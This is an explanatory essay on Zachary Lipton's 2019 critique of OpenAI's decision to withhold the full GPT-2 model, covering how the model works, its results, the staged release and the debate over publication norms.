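# Zachary Lipton's "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues" and the dispute over withholding GPT-2

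## What OpenAI announced and what it held back

GPT-2 is a language model, a computer program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and can write text one word at a time. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would misuse it. The decision made headlines, and several prominent researchers criticised it. OpenAI released the full model nine months later.

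One of the critics was Zachary Lipton, an assistant professor of machine learning and operations research at Carnegie Mellon University. Within days he published *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019) on his blog, Approximately Correct, which he runs partly to inform the public about the state of machine learning.

### How a language model works

A language model gives a probability to a whole sequence of words by breaking the sequence into steps. The rule for doing so is the chain rule of probability:

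P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on to the end. A program that can predict the next word from the words before it can therefore assign a probability to any sentence.

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A reader expects *blue*, *green* or *clear* next, not *refrigerator*. If a model gives *blue* a probability of 0.2 and *refrigerator* a probability of 0.000001 (the figures are invented), it rates the sentence ending in *blue* 200,000 times as probable as the other, because the eight words they share contribute equally to both probabilities. To write, the program draws a word at random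 according to the probabilities, say *blue*, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the tenth word. GPT-2 produces a page of prose by repeating that step several hundred times.

GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words, as Radford, Wu and colleagues explained in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), OpenAI's technical paper on the model. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Common words have their own tokens, and the program builds rare words from pieces, so it can handle any string of text. It uses at most the previous 1,024 tokens to predict the next one. For many of their printed samples, Radford and colleagues let the program draw only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which excludes unlikely choices.

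The model calculates the probabilities using a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, these numbers are arbitrary and the predictions are useless. During training, the computer works through real text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The trained values are called weights, and the number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size.

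Most of the dispute over GPT-2 is about the weights. Training takes a large collection of text, working code and a lot of computing time, and anyone who obtains the weights can skip all of it. They can run the model on their own machines, where its maker cannot see what they do with it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a narrower set of text. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, after which it could write reviews for a chosen star rating and product category. Legitimate users want weights for much the same reasons. In a 2025 statement about plans for OpenAI's first open language model since GPT-2, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, mentioned custom fine-tuning, running models on one's own premises and full control of data (quoted in Willison, 2025). Publication is also hard to undo, because nobody can recall the copies other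 people have already made.

### GPT-2 and its results

The full model has about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI described it as a direct scale-up of its earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the training data. Both are Transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017 that can draw on all the earlier tokens in its window when it predicts the next one. Radford and colleagues made only a few changes to GPT's design. They trained the new model in four sizes. The smallest was equivalent to the original GPT, and the second smallest was equivalent to the largest version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018.

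Radford and colleagues assembled a new set of training text. Earlier researchers had mostly trained on a single kind of writing, such as news or Wikipedia, while the big general scrapes of the web contained a lot of gibberish. To select better pages, the team relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, and collected the pages behind every outbound link that had earned at least three "karma", the site's points for approval. That gave them 45 million links, which yielded slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, after they removed duplicates and cleaned up the rest. They left out Wikipedia because many standard tests draw on it, and a model that had already seen the test material would get inflated scores.

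OpenAI then tested GPT-2 "zero-shot", without training it on material from the test in question. It beat the best previous result on seven of eight standard language-modelling datasets.

The LAMBADA benchmark tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, chosen so that a human needs at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. GPT-2 got 63.24% right, compared with a previous record of 59.23% and a human score above 95%. Many of the model's wrong answers continued the sentence sensibly but could not have ended it, so Radford and colleagues blocked the most common function words, which raised accuracy from 52.66% to 63.24%.

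The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a system can resolve ambiguities that require common sense, such as what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". GPT-2 scored 70.70%. The previous best was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. The test has only 273 questions, so the improvement is about 19 more correct answers.

Other results were poor, and Radford and colleagues said so openly. They got the model to summarise news stories by adding "TL;DR:" after the text. The summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the story on the usual measure, which counts overlap with a reference summary. At translating English into French, GPT-2 did slightly worse than word-by-word substitution from a bilingual word list. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look things up managed 30 to 50%. Alec Radford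 tried 100 of the same questions and got 14 right, or 17 by his own more generous count. The researchers concluded that zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" for practical applications.

GPT-2's writing caught the public's attention. The best-known sample begins with two human-written sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued for nine paragraphs in the style of a news report, quoting a named biologist and giving a theory of the animals' origin. It also described the unicorns as having four horns. Radford and colleagues had picked this sample as the best of ten. They also checked whether the model was copying its training text. Most of its samples shared less than 1% of their eight-word sequences with that text, a lower rate than for real web pages the model had not seen.

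In the blog post announcing GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen the displayed samples by hand and that getting a good one usually took a few tries. It estimated that about half of the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, but said the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. OpenAI also listed recurring faults: the text repeated itself, switched topics for no reason, and sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

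By these figures, the model was good at continuing a text but poor at most other language tasks. Someone who wanted a plausible fake article could generate several and keep the best, so a 50% success rate was not much of an obstacle, but the model was much less useful to someone who needed correct answers.

### What came out on 14 February 2019

OpenAI published three things that day besides the blog post itself:

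- the technical paper, with the model's dimensions, the recipe for the dataset and the test results;
- the smallest of the four models, with its weights;
- the sampling code, the program that draws words from a trained model to produce text.

OpenAI withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the three larger models. Outsiders could read how OpenAI had built GPT-2 and try a version with about a twelfth of the parameters. To get the full model, they would have had to collect the text, write the training code and pay for the computing themselves. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that some groups could do this.

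The post gave a short list of hoped-for uses (writing assistants, better dialogue systems, translation, speech recognition) and then a list of feared ones. OpenAI could imagine people using such models to

- generate misleading news articles,
- impersonate others online,
- automate abusive or faked posts on social media,
- automate spam and phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

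OpenAI added that there might be other malicious uses it could not yet anticipate. People already did all four of the listed things by hand. OpenAI was worried about cost and volume. It wrote of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" and grouped the model with faked images, audio and video as technologies that make disinformation cheaper to produce.

### The releases from February to November

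OpenAI released the larger models one at a time. It had miscounted the parameters at first, and later added a note beside the published code saying that the original figures "were wrong due to an error". Both sets of figures are still in use, so the same model may appear as "117M" in one place and "124M" in another. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy on LAMBADA, which Radford and colleagues reported for all four sizes in February.

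| Date of release (2019) | Parameters as first stated | Corrected count | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | 45.99% |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | 55.48% |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | 60.12% |
| 5 November | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | 63.24% |

Nagel (2019), in *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, reported the last of these releases the day it happened. The public version had 8% as many parameters as the full model in February, just under a quarter as many in May and half as many in August. On the LAMBADA benchmark, though, the August model scored within about three percentage points of the full one, and the biggest gain had come in May. One benchmark is not enough to determine how useful each size would have been to a forger, but these scores suggest that the final release improved the model less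 than the doubling in size implies.

OpenAI's February post did not lay out this sequence or say that the larger models would ever come out. OpenAI called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and promised to discuss the strategy in public again after six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in a May update to the same post, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models over time, with pauses for people to study each model and the effects of releasing it. In the update, OpenAI also said it would share the two largest models with selected partners in AI and security research while withholding them from the public. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described the May policy as a revision of OpenAI's stance, which seems right.

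OpenAI still had no firm timetable when it released the 774-million-parameter model in August. It planned to publish the full model "in a few months" but said that misuse or a partner's findings could change that plan. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of ways to publish AI systems, defines staged release as release in steps over a predetermined period and gives GPT-2 as an example. GPT-2 was released in steps, but the period was only loosely set in advance. Lipton wrote his post in February, three months before the policy had a name, and was responding to an open-ended refusal to release the full model.

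## Lipton's argument that GPT-2 was ordinary research and the alarm unwarranted

Lipton published his post on Approximately Correct on 17 February 2019, three days after OpenAI's announcement. The date appears in the post's original web address, which Subbu Vincent lists as further reading in *Open Source AI*, a 2020 teaching case from Santa Clara University. Lipton first described the research that led up to GPT-2, then asked whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model and why any of this was news.

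### From ELMo to GPT-2

Lipton's history starts with ELMo, which the research group AllenNLP released in 2018. ELMo combines two kinds of large language model, one that predicts each word from the words before it and one that predicts it from the words after it. AllenNLP showed that what these models had learned could improve the best results on several other language tasks. Google's BERT, which came next, used the Transformer design and learned by filling in missing words. By Lipton's account, both models were widely known among people working in or near the field by early 2019.

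His third example was a Transformer that Google's Magenta team trained in December 2018 on piano pieces instead of text. Lipton, who has a background as a musician, seldom gets excited about computer-generated music, but the long-term coherence of the pieces it generated startled him. GPT-2 showed a similar improvement in prose two months later. He called OpenAI's model impressive and its results "interesting but not surprising", a step in the direction the whole field was already moving.

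Lipton left GPT, which OpenAI had scaled up to make GPT-2, out of his list. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay that asked the laboratory to release GPT-2, included GPT in a similar list. The omission makes OpenAI look more like a follower than it was, but adding GPT would only have helped Lipton's case.

Whether the results were surprising is harder to settle. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe (2019) agreed that OpenAI had contributed no new algorithm. But Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and a former OpenAI intern, had spent part of 2016 searching a dialogue system's output for one plausible sentence, and found the unicorn story shocking. Lowe thought that a colleague shown the story a day before the announcement would not have believed that a machine wrote it. Both Lipton and Lowe can be right, because Lipton was judging the method and Lowe the text. Anyone who knew the method could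 expect a bigger model to do better, but could not tell from the method alone how much better. The text matters more for the question of misuse, because a forger can use convincing text whether or not the technique is new.

Lipton wrote that GPT-2 was good work and probably publishable, so he did not mean "ordinary" as an insult. GPT-2 is a rather good example of the kind of progress he had described almost seven months earlier. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that reviewers overvalued technical novelty, when progress often comes from better data, careful tuning or the use of existing methods on new problems.

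The post contains a factual slip. Lipton wrote that OpenAI was keeping the dataset, code and model weights private, but OpenAI had released the smallest model with its weights, along with the code for generating text. The error doesn't undermine his argument, which concerns the full model, but it makes the decision seem more secretive than it was.

### What withholding could achieve

Lipton found the decision puzzling because it seemed to presume that OpenAI had something other laboratories lacked. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

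1. Withholding a model helps only if others lack the technology.
2. GPT-2 is mainstream research, made with tools the whole field uses.
3. Tens of equally strong laboratories could therefore be expected to produce something like it in "a month or two".
4. So withholding GPT-2 achieves nothing.

The claim that GPT-2 was mainstream is hard to dispute, because the techniques it built on were already public. EFF, a digital-rights group that also criticised OpenAI, pointed out that researchers had fully published most of the past year's big advances in language modelling.

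A rough cost estimate also supported the idea that many groups could copy the model. Jeremy Howard, of the research and teaching group fast.ai, published it two days before Lipton's post in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He started from the original GPT, which took eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 processors for a month, or about $50,000 at Amazon's rental prices, and doubled that to allow for trial and error. A group willing to wait could buy eight processors and train for ten months, for about $20,000. Many small organisations could not afford these sums, but a well-funded laboratory or a government could.

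A laboratory that can copy a model may not publish the copy, though. If ten laboratories trained their own GPT-2 and all kept the weights private, a spammer who couldn't afford to train one would be no better off. Lipton's argument depended on at least one of them publishing. That was a reasonable assumption given how open the field was in 2019, but he did not argue for it.

Lipton's argument depends most on its first step, that withholding the model achieves nothing, which is true only if a delay of a month or two is worthless. Howard made nearly the same forecast as Lipton, expecting another organisation to need at least a couple of months to copy the model, but he counted the delay as a benefit. He compared the case to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details. But he also worried that people without $100,000 to spend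 would be unable to study the model or build defences, and he ended undecided about whether OpenAI was right.

A reader named Kaj raised the same problem in the comments under Lipton's post. Kaj pointed out that OpenAI had said in its announcement that it expected others to reproduce the model. OpenAI wanted to limit who could do so at first and to give researchers more time to discuss what to publish. On this view, the decision would not be a failure if someone reproduced the model after two months, provided people had used the time for that discussion.

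Lipton answered that attempting to address a question and convincingly answering it are different things. He then gave three objections:

- the model had not deserved the media blitz in the first place;
- withholding this particular model achieved nothing;
- a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion of malicious use.

The complaint about the media blitz has little to do with Kaj's point. The claim that withholding achieved nothing repeats the conclusion Kaj had just challenged, without explaining why extra time would be useless. The objection to the publicity is much better, because there Lipton accepts OpenAI's goal and disputes the means. He wanted a public conversation that began with the underlying social problems and the actual threats. He thought OpenAI had mixed a shallow discussion of dangers with self-promotion. He respected its researchers but said that they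 "persistently mishandle the press". If he was right about that, people might spend the months OpenAI gained arguing about OpenAI.

### The danger Lipton accepted

Despite the title of his post, Lipton agreed with OpenAI that the technology posed "some societal risks". He also allowed that both OpenAI and its critics might have "an element of truth" on their side, and that OpenAI's staff might have been genuinely worried when they saw the fake articles their model could write. He disputed that keeping one model private would reduce the risk.

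Lipton said he had regarded the risk as real since 2015, when he trained neural networks to fabricate product reviews. *Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews* (Lipton, Vikram and McAuley, 2015) described that work. The researchers trained a network on reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where enthusiasts rate beers, to write one character at a time. In such a network, the effect of the initial input tends to fade over a long passage, so they supplied the relevant information again at every character. This was the reviewer and the beer or, in other versions, the star rating or the type of beer.

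The network learned the styles of nearly 1,000 reviewers. In one example it wrote a review of a Belgian-style white beer in the style of a user called Mosstrooper, whose own review of that beer was not in the training data. It reproduced Mosstrooper's habit of spelling out a heading for each part of the review. Like Mosstrooper's real review, the generated review mentioned a golden colour, citrus and a hint of wheat. Towards the end it included an off-topic sentence about a brewing company's party.

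In tests, the network was better at imitating people than at describing beers. Lipton and his co-authors measured its uncertainty as perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing the next character from four equally likely candidates. The average was 4.23 with no extra information, 4.48 (slightly worse) when the network was given the beer under review, and 2.26 when it was given the reviewer. A few badly predicted reviews can distort these averages, and the medians are much closer together. The median was 2.22 with no extra information, 2.17 with the beer and 2.03 with the reviewer, so naming the beer helped slightly and naming the reviewer helped more. When used to identify who had written a review, the network named the right person 91.9% of the time.

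The precedent is fair, since impersonation was one of the uses OpenAI feared in 2019, but it is awkward for Lipton in two ways. First, by his own later account he had seen a danger, yet he and his colleagues published in the usual way. They presented the network as a step towards better recommendations, which would tell customers what they were likely to think of a product, and did not discuss misuse. OpenAI said the field should reconsider this habit. Second, the network was far narrower than GPT-2. Beer reviews nearly always cover appearance, smell, taste, texture and drinkability in that order, so it had a template to follow, whereas GPT-2 could continue a news story on many subjects. The 2015 work shows that the risk was not new in 2019, but not that it had stayed the same size.

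### Why it was news

Lipton also asked why so many journalists had covered a routine advance. He singled out a Guardian article with a headline about bracing for the robot apocalypse and a Wired article describing the program as too dangerous to make public. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* suggested that the headlines should have read "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator."

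Lipton attributed the coverage to reader demand. He argued that news ought to depend on supply, since nobody can report an event that did not happen. But some subjects, among which he named AI, Bitcoin and the Kardashians, have an audience that will read new articles whatever happened that day. Publishers do not want to waste those readers, so they press journalists for more stories. The blogs of famous corporate labs provide material just reliable enough to print, which lets the people who run those blogs push almost any story they like.

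Lipton had been developing this view for two years. In *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, a March 2017 post on Approximately Correct, he recalled that his KDnuggets articles on deep learning had drawn around ten times as many readers as other data-science stories. He argued that few researchers wanted to write for the public and few journalists understood the subject, leaving the coverage to opportunists. He worried that voters and politicians could not sensibly regulate a technology they misunderstood. In the comments he named a few writers who did describe AI clearly, including Jack Clark, a former Bloomberg journalist who had joined OpenAI. By February 2019 Clark was OpenAI's policy director and was defending the GPT-2 decision on Twitter, wearing what Lipton called his "communications cap".

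Lipton and Steinhardt had put part of the blame on researchers. They listed four bad habits in machine-learning papers: passing off speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. They suspected that attention and business opportunities were rewarding such work, and warned that it could mislead the public. One of their examples of misused language was "reading comprehension", a grand name for making accurate predictions on particular datasets. OpenAI's announcement said that GPT-2 could perform "rudimentary reading comprehension", the sort of wording Lipton had warned about, though he did not mention it in his post.

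The first commenter under the GPT-2 post doubted Lipton's theory of demand, writing that most people who read about the Kardashians do not go looking for them but see a headline and click. If so, publishers and press offices create much of the demand that Lipton described as already there. This would weaken his explanation but strengthen his criticism of corporate publicity.

Another commenter, Bruce, who directed a centre for communication and health at Northwestern University, thought the story was newsworthy. He had published machine-learning papers in the 1980s but had not known that computers could now write such long, coherent passages. Work that Lipton saw as normal science could be stunning to people outside the field. Lipton agreed that the public should know the state of the art, but objected to their learning about it from a splashy press release with a poorly explained policy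 agenda.

Lipton also gave too little weight to the news value of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research organisation was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons. A reporter could accept everything Lipton said about the model and still have good reason to cover the decision. His complaint is fair against headlines about an apocalypse, but weaker against articles about whether laboratories should start withholding their work.

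### Other critics of the decision

James Vincent's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), published in The Verge, reported that many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and "inadvertently stoking 'mass hysteria'". The phrase matches Lipton's title, but Vincent did not name him. The IAPP's summary of the article for privacy professionals, *Decision to withhold algorithm creates ethics discussion in AI*, dropped "inadvertently" and reported researchers as saying that the decision "creates" mass hysteria. Lipton himself blamed the economics of the press as well as OpenAI.

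Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, was among the most outspoken critics. She shared Lipton's doubt that secrecy would stop a determined group. As Vincent reported, she thought the necessary computing power was beyond most academics but fairly easy for a well-funded propaganda operation to obtain. Her main concern was the effect on research. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported her view that withholding the model hurt students and researchers in marginalised communities, who had the least access to resources. Her argument adds a reason, missing from Lipton's, to think that withholding the model was harmful and not merely pointless.

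Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, questioned the danger more directly. He told Vincent that the quality of the writing rarely limits fake news, because much of it is copied and pasted from other stories. He added that spam filters also look at signals such as the sender's internet address and recent activity, so fluent prose would not get a spammer very far. Rao's objection does not depend on how quickly others could copy GPT-2. But it covers only some of the feared uses, because copying and pasting is a poor way to imitate a particular person or to write thousands of comments that all look different.

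Yoav Goldberg and Ben Recht, two other well-known researchers, mostly made jokes, which Lipton called "comedic jabs". Vincent described a running gag in which researchers jokingly announced a breakthrough that was too dangerous to share. The gag relied on the same idea as Lipton's argument, that if OpenAI could say this about ordinary work, anyone could. Lowe disliked the sarcasm and warned that students, who copy the attitudes of famous researchers, might learn to dismiss the social effects of their work before thinking about them.

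### The identification problem

Toby Shevlane later used Lipton's argument in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work. The thesis drew on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021, as well as blog posts and other public sources. Shevlane quoted the passage in which Lipton calls OpenAI's decision puzzling, attributing it only to "another researcher". He used it to illustrate what he called the identification problem, which is that a laboratory that wants to slow the spread of a dangerous capability must first find one that is both risky and not yet widely available.

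The way AI researchers publish makes this difficult. Credit for a paper goes mainly to the first and last authors, so large teams have little reason to spend years on one project. A DeepMind researcher told Shevlane that a product like Gmail would suffer if its makers ranked everyone who worked on it the way authors are ranked on a paper. Researchers therefore publish many small advances, and a breakthrough builds up across dozens of papers. Shevlane also quoted a sarcastic tweet, "So it's dangerous now," about GPT-2 beating the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points of perplexity.

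Shevlane's explanation is partly a reply to Lipton. He agreed that the methods behind GPT-2 were not new, but he thought the quality of its text was, and that other researchers were only just coming within reach of it. That made GPT-2 an unusually good candidate for a delayed release. His explanation also shows a problem with Lipton's reasoning. In a field that advances in small steps, a critic can call almost any model ordinary by comparing it with the one before. If that argument were accepted every time, a laboratory could never justify withholding a model, however capable models became. Lipton could answer that withholding is futile in such a field, and Shevlane found that it depends on cooperation that a scattered research community struggles to provide. But that would be a claim about the whole field, and Lipton had presented his as a claim about GPT-2.

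Lipton's point holds without this difficulty for some dangers. Governments could use language models to sort and search people's messages, for instance, but Shevlane noted that GPT-2 was at best slightly better at such tasks than BERT, which was already public. Withholding GPT-2 could have made little difference to that danger. A laboratory that must justify secrecy by pointing to something new will therefore tend to discuss new risks, such as fake articles, and leave out older ones that may be just as serious.

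Shevlane identified another obstacle in how scientists award credit. A powerful new capability often earns a laboratory both praise and suspicion, so it can hardly warn that its model is dangerous without seeming to boast. University researchers already felt that corporate laboratories were better at marketing and got more than their share of citations. Many of them took OpenAI's warning as a claim to a breakthrough. Lipton's complaint that OpenAI seemed to think itself "somehow special" fits this pattern closely. He treated the warning as a claim that OpenAI was better than other laboratories, and answered that dozens of them were just as good.

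## The case for withholding the model, and the charge of publicity

OpenAI did not expect to keep GPT-2's abilities to itself for long, and its staff and defenders made a limited case for withholding the full model. They argued that a delay would gain time, that nobody could take back a release, and that researchers needed to practice careful publication before models became more dangerous. Lipton's claim that GPT-2 was ordinary research considerably weakens the argument about time but has little bearing on the argument about practice.

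### Buying time

OpenAI wrote in its February post that withholding the model "limits the initial set of organizations" that might reproduce and publish it, and gives the field more time to discuss the implications. Training a copy cost tens of thousands of dollars, so withholding the model mostly stops people with little money, and only until someone publishes a copy.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, thought even this was worth having. He defended the decision in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to The Gradient's earlier essay calling for the model's release, published in the same magazine. One of his main worries was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. His example was the fake comments backing the US Federal Communications Commission when it rejected net neutrality. Those comments were detectable because nearly all of them followed the same format.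 Writing varied comments by hand is slow and expensive, but GPT-2 could produce any number of short, different ones. Its tendency to contradict itself in longer pieces would matter less in short comments.

Zelikman concluded that OpenAI's choice was justified, although he expected a working copy to appear online within a few months. He also admitted that governments and large corporations, which stood to gain the most from such a model, could train their own. He thought the delay was useful because it gave lawmakers some chance to respond. He favoured giving the model to some non-profit institutions under contract, for specific research.

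Withholding the model to give people time to prepare helps only if they can prepare, and they may need the model to do so. Howard set out the case for release on these grounds because he thought it had received little thoughtful attention. He thought the most likely attacker was a foreign government that could pay for its own copy. The only practical defence he could see was to use the same tools to identify disinformation and push back against it, and he thought a large community would do this better than a few laboratories. But release would also bring malicious use sooner, so he ended undecided.

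Miles Brundage, an OpenAI research scientist who worked on AI's effects on society, responded to the related complaint that academics would fall behind. He told Vincent that the laboratory knew about this trade-off and was considering ways to let more people test the model. In May, OpenAI shared the larger models with partners and published about 250,000 samples of generated text for each model, including the full one, at each sampling setting. Researchers could use the samples to build detectors without the weights, which met part of Howard's objection. But a detector trained on them might miss text from a fine-tuned version, and most outsiders could not test this because they could not fine-tune the full model.

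The belief that openness helps defenders comes largely from computer security, where a company that learns of a flaw can write a patch. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares computer security with AI and concludes that openness probably does less for security in AI. EFF had already criticized OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure" on the grounds that believable fake news has no vendor who could fix it. That point also weakens the case for publishing, since publication wouldn't lead to a patch either.

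### Waiting while uncertain

If OpenAI withheld the model and later decided that it had been too cautious, it could publish the next day, but it could not recall published copies after seeing serious misuse. This difference can justify waiting even when release seems likely to turn out better.

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 20 and a 10% chance of a harm of 100 (the figures are invented). Releasing it now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average. Suppose also that waiting six months reduces the benefit by 5 but reveals whether the model is harmful. The laboratory then releases the model only if it is harmless, for an average of 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, so waiting is better. If the laboratory learns nothing in those six months and releases the model anyway, the average falls to 15 − 0.1 × 100 = 5.

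The argument therefore works only if the laboratory learns something while it waits and other laboratories also hold back, because a rival's copy could do the same harm. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2's results within a month or two, which would leave little time to learn anything.

OpenAI tried to learn about misuse by releasing smaller versions first. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Shevlane that sharing a model openly shows whether people can misuse it, but that by then "it's too late". Starting with a weaker version partly avoids this problem. Before the May release, OpenAI considered evidence of real use, how easily people could get coherent text from each size, and how soon others might publish something similar. But a forger might ignore a small model that writes badly and adopt a larger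 one that writes well, so a few months without reported misuse of a small model are weak evidence about the full one.

The February decision is harder to defend on these grounds, because OpenAI had given no date or plan for a final release. The EFF objected that no finite delay would reduce the danger, because powerful institutions would make their own copies in the meantime, while the public still understood the risks poorly.

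### Practice for more dangerous models

OpenAI had written in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. In the February post, it presented GPT-2 as a possible early case of this and hoped the experiment would help other researchers think about their own releases. Clark told MIT Technology Review that if researchers built artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, they would need "a huge amount of historical examples" to draw on. Zelikman likewise called GPT-2 a "good toy example" and wanted the field to use less serious cases to work out its guidelines.

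This argument does not require GPT-2 to be dangerous, or even new. If Lipton was right that GPT-2 was unremarkable, OpenAI could practise on it, because wrongly releasing or wrongly withholding it would do little harm. Chip Huyen, a deep-learning engineer at Nvidia, took nearly this position, telling MIT Technology Review that a staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for future projects.

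Withholding GPT-2 could set a bad precedent. EFF noted that private laboratories already had reasons to keep datasets and code to themselves, but that a culture of openness gave them a social incentive to publish. If OpenAI made secrecy respectable, a company could cite safety when it wanted to protect a product.

OpenAI also needed to make clear which danger it was practising for. It called the decision an experiment, but the reason it gave for withholding GPT-2 was the risk of misuse. Brundage admitted to Vincent that OpenAI should have separated GPT-2's risks from those of a broader class of systems. The admission matters because the argument for withholding GPT-2 as practice depends on the risks of that broader class. People who took the warning to be about GPT-2, and then found GPT-2 mostly harmless, would have reason to discount the next warning.

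### Connor Leahy's copy

In June 2019 the argument about practice persuaded Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany whom the warnings about GPT-2 had not convinced. He had spent about 200 hours training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with free computing from Google that he valued at around $43,000. He told Shevlane that he had seen OpenAI as "a big entity that's hoarding information". The mystery around GPT-2 had also made the project more attractive, because "it was much cooler to do something scary".

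On 6 June Leahy (2019) published *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, announcing that he would release his model on 1 July and asking readers to change his mind. By the next day he was on a call with Clark and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI's post had, referring to Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy learned from this and became less confident, but he still intended to release the model.

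He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris did not think publishing the model would do much direct harm. He worried about far more powerful systems, whose makers would need to take their time, and he saw the staged release as an early step towards norms that would let them do so.

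Leahy changed his mind at once because he did not want to be known as the first person to break such a norm. On 13 June he announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would keep the model private. He wrote that researchers should be able to delay a release without fearing ridicule, even if their concerns turn out to be wrong. He still stood by most of his first essay.

By then Leahy also knew he was giving up very little. In an addendum to the essay, he reported that his copy had a perplexity of 109.47 on LAMBADA, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2 (lower is better). He doubted that it was as dangerous a text generator as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download, but he thought someone might use it to build a better copy more quickly.

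Readers of *The Hacker Learns to Trust* on LessWrong, an online forum, disagreed about Leahy's motives. One thought he had responded mainly to respectful attention from prestigious people, and that withholding such a weak model was purely symbolic. Another answered that an hour with OpenAI's staff had brought him plenty of that attention without changing his decision. This is a good answer, but it leaves open whether Leahy would have withheld a copy that matched the original.

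### Was it a publicity stunt?

OpenAI had emailed selected journalists before the announcement under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing until a set time, which is why so many articles appeared on 14 February. The embargo is weak evidence of a stunt, and The Next Web, which was otherwise scathing, described it as normal practice.

The complaint about who had seen the model is more serious. Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, wrote on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had, and that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". EFF criticised OpenAI for giving a few journalists access to the full model while refusing it to academics. A journalist could see that the text was impressive but needed independent experts to explain how unusual the model was. EFF suggested OpenAI could at least have hosted a discussion between journalists and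 academics.

EFF also complained that OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of risks, with nothing like a rigorous assessment. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, was more favorable, crediting OpenAI with giving evidence of the model's abilities, describing what it was and was not releasing, and listing its concerns. Both descriptions are accurate, because OpenAI documented what GPT-2 could do far better than it documented the harm that might follow.

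Shevlane's interviews are the best evidence about motives. A senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, recalled staff wondering in 2018 whether they should worry about "deep fakes for text". People told Cameron not to release the model before that year's American midterm elections. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit while in an airport, and was startled by how good it had become. He posted samples for colleagues, noting which attempt had produced each one so that they would not see only the best results, and they grew more alarmed.

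Cameron also said that withholding the model was "a symbolic thing". He and his colleagues wanted to see what would happen if they took a stand and departed from the default. They were also thinking of Google, whose researchers had written in January 2019 about Transformer-XL, a related design, and listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting uses. Cameron did not expect Google to be cautious about releasing such a system, so he concluded that OpenAI should "try and frame this" before others started talking about it.

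These recollections come from people with an interest in appearing sincere, but the remarks about symbolism and framing are unflattering enough to be credible. Older evidence also supports their sincerity. Six months before the announcement, Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) reported that Clark thought some potentially harmful research should stay unpublished, at least in rare cases. In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, lead author Brundage and his co-authors asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings. He was still interested in the subject after leaving OpenAI, when he accused the company of "rewriting the history" of how it deployed potentially risky systems, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history*.

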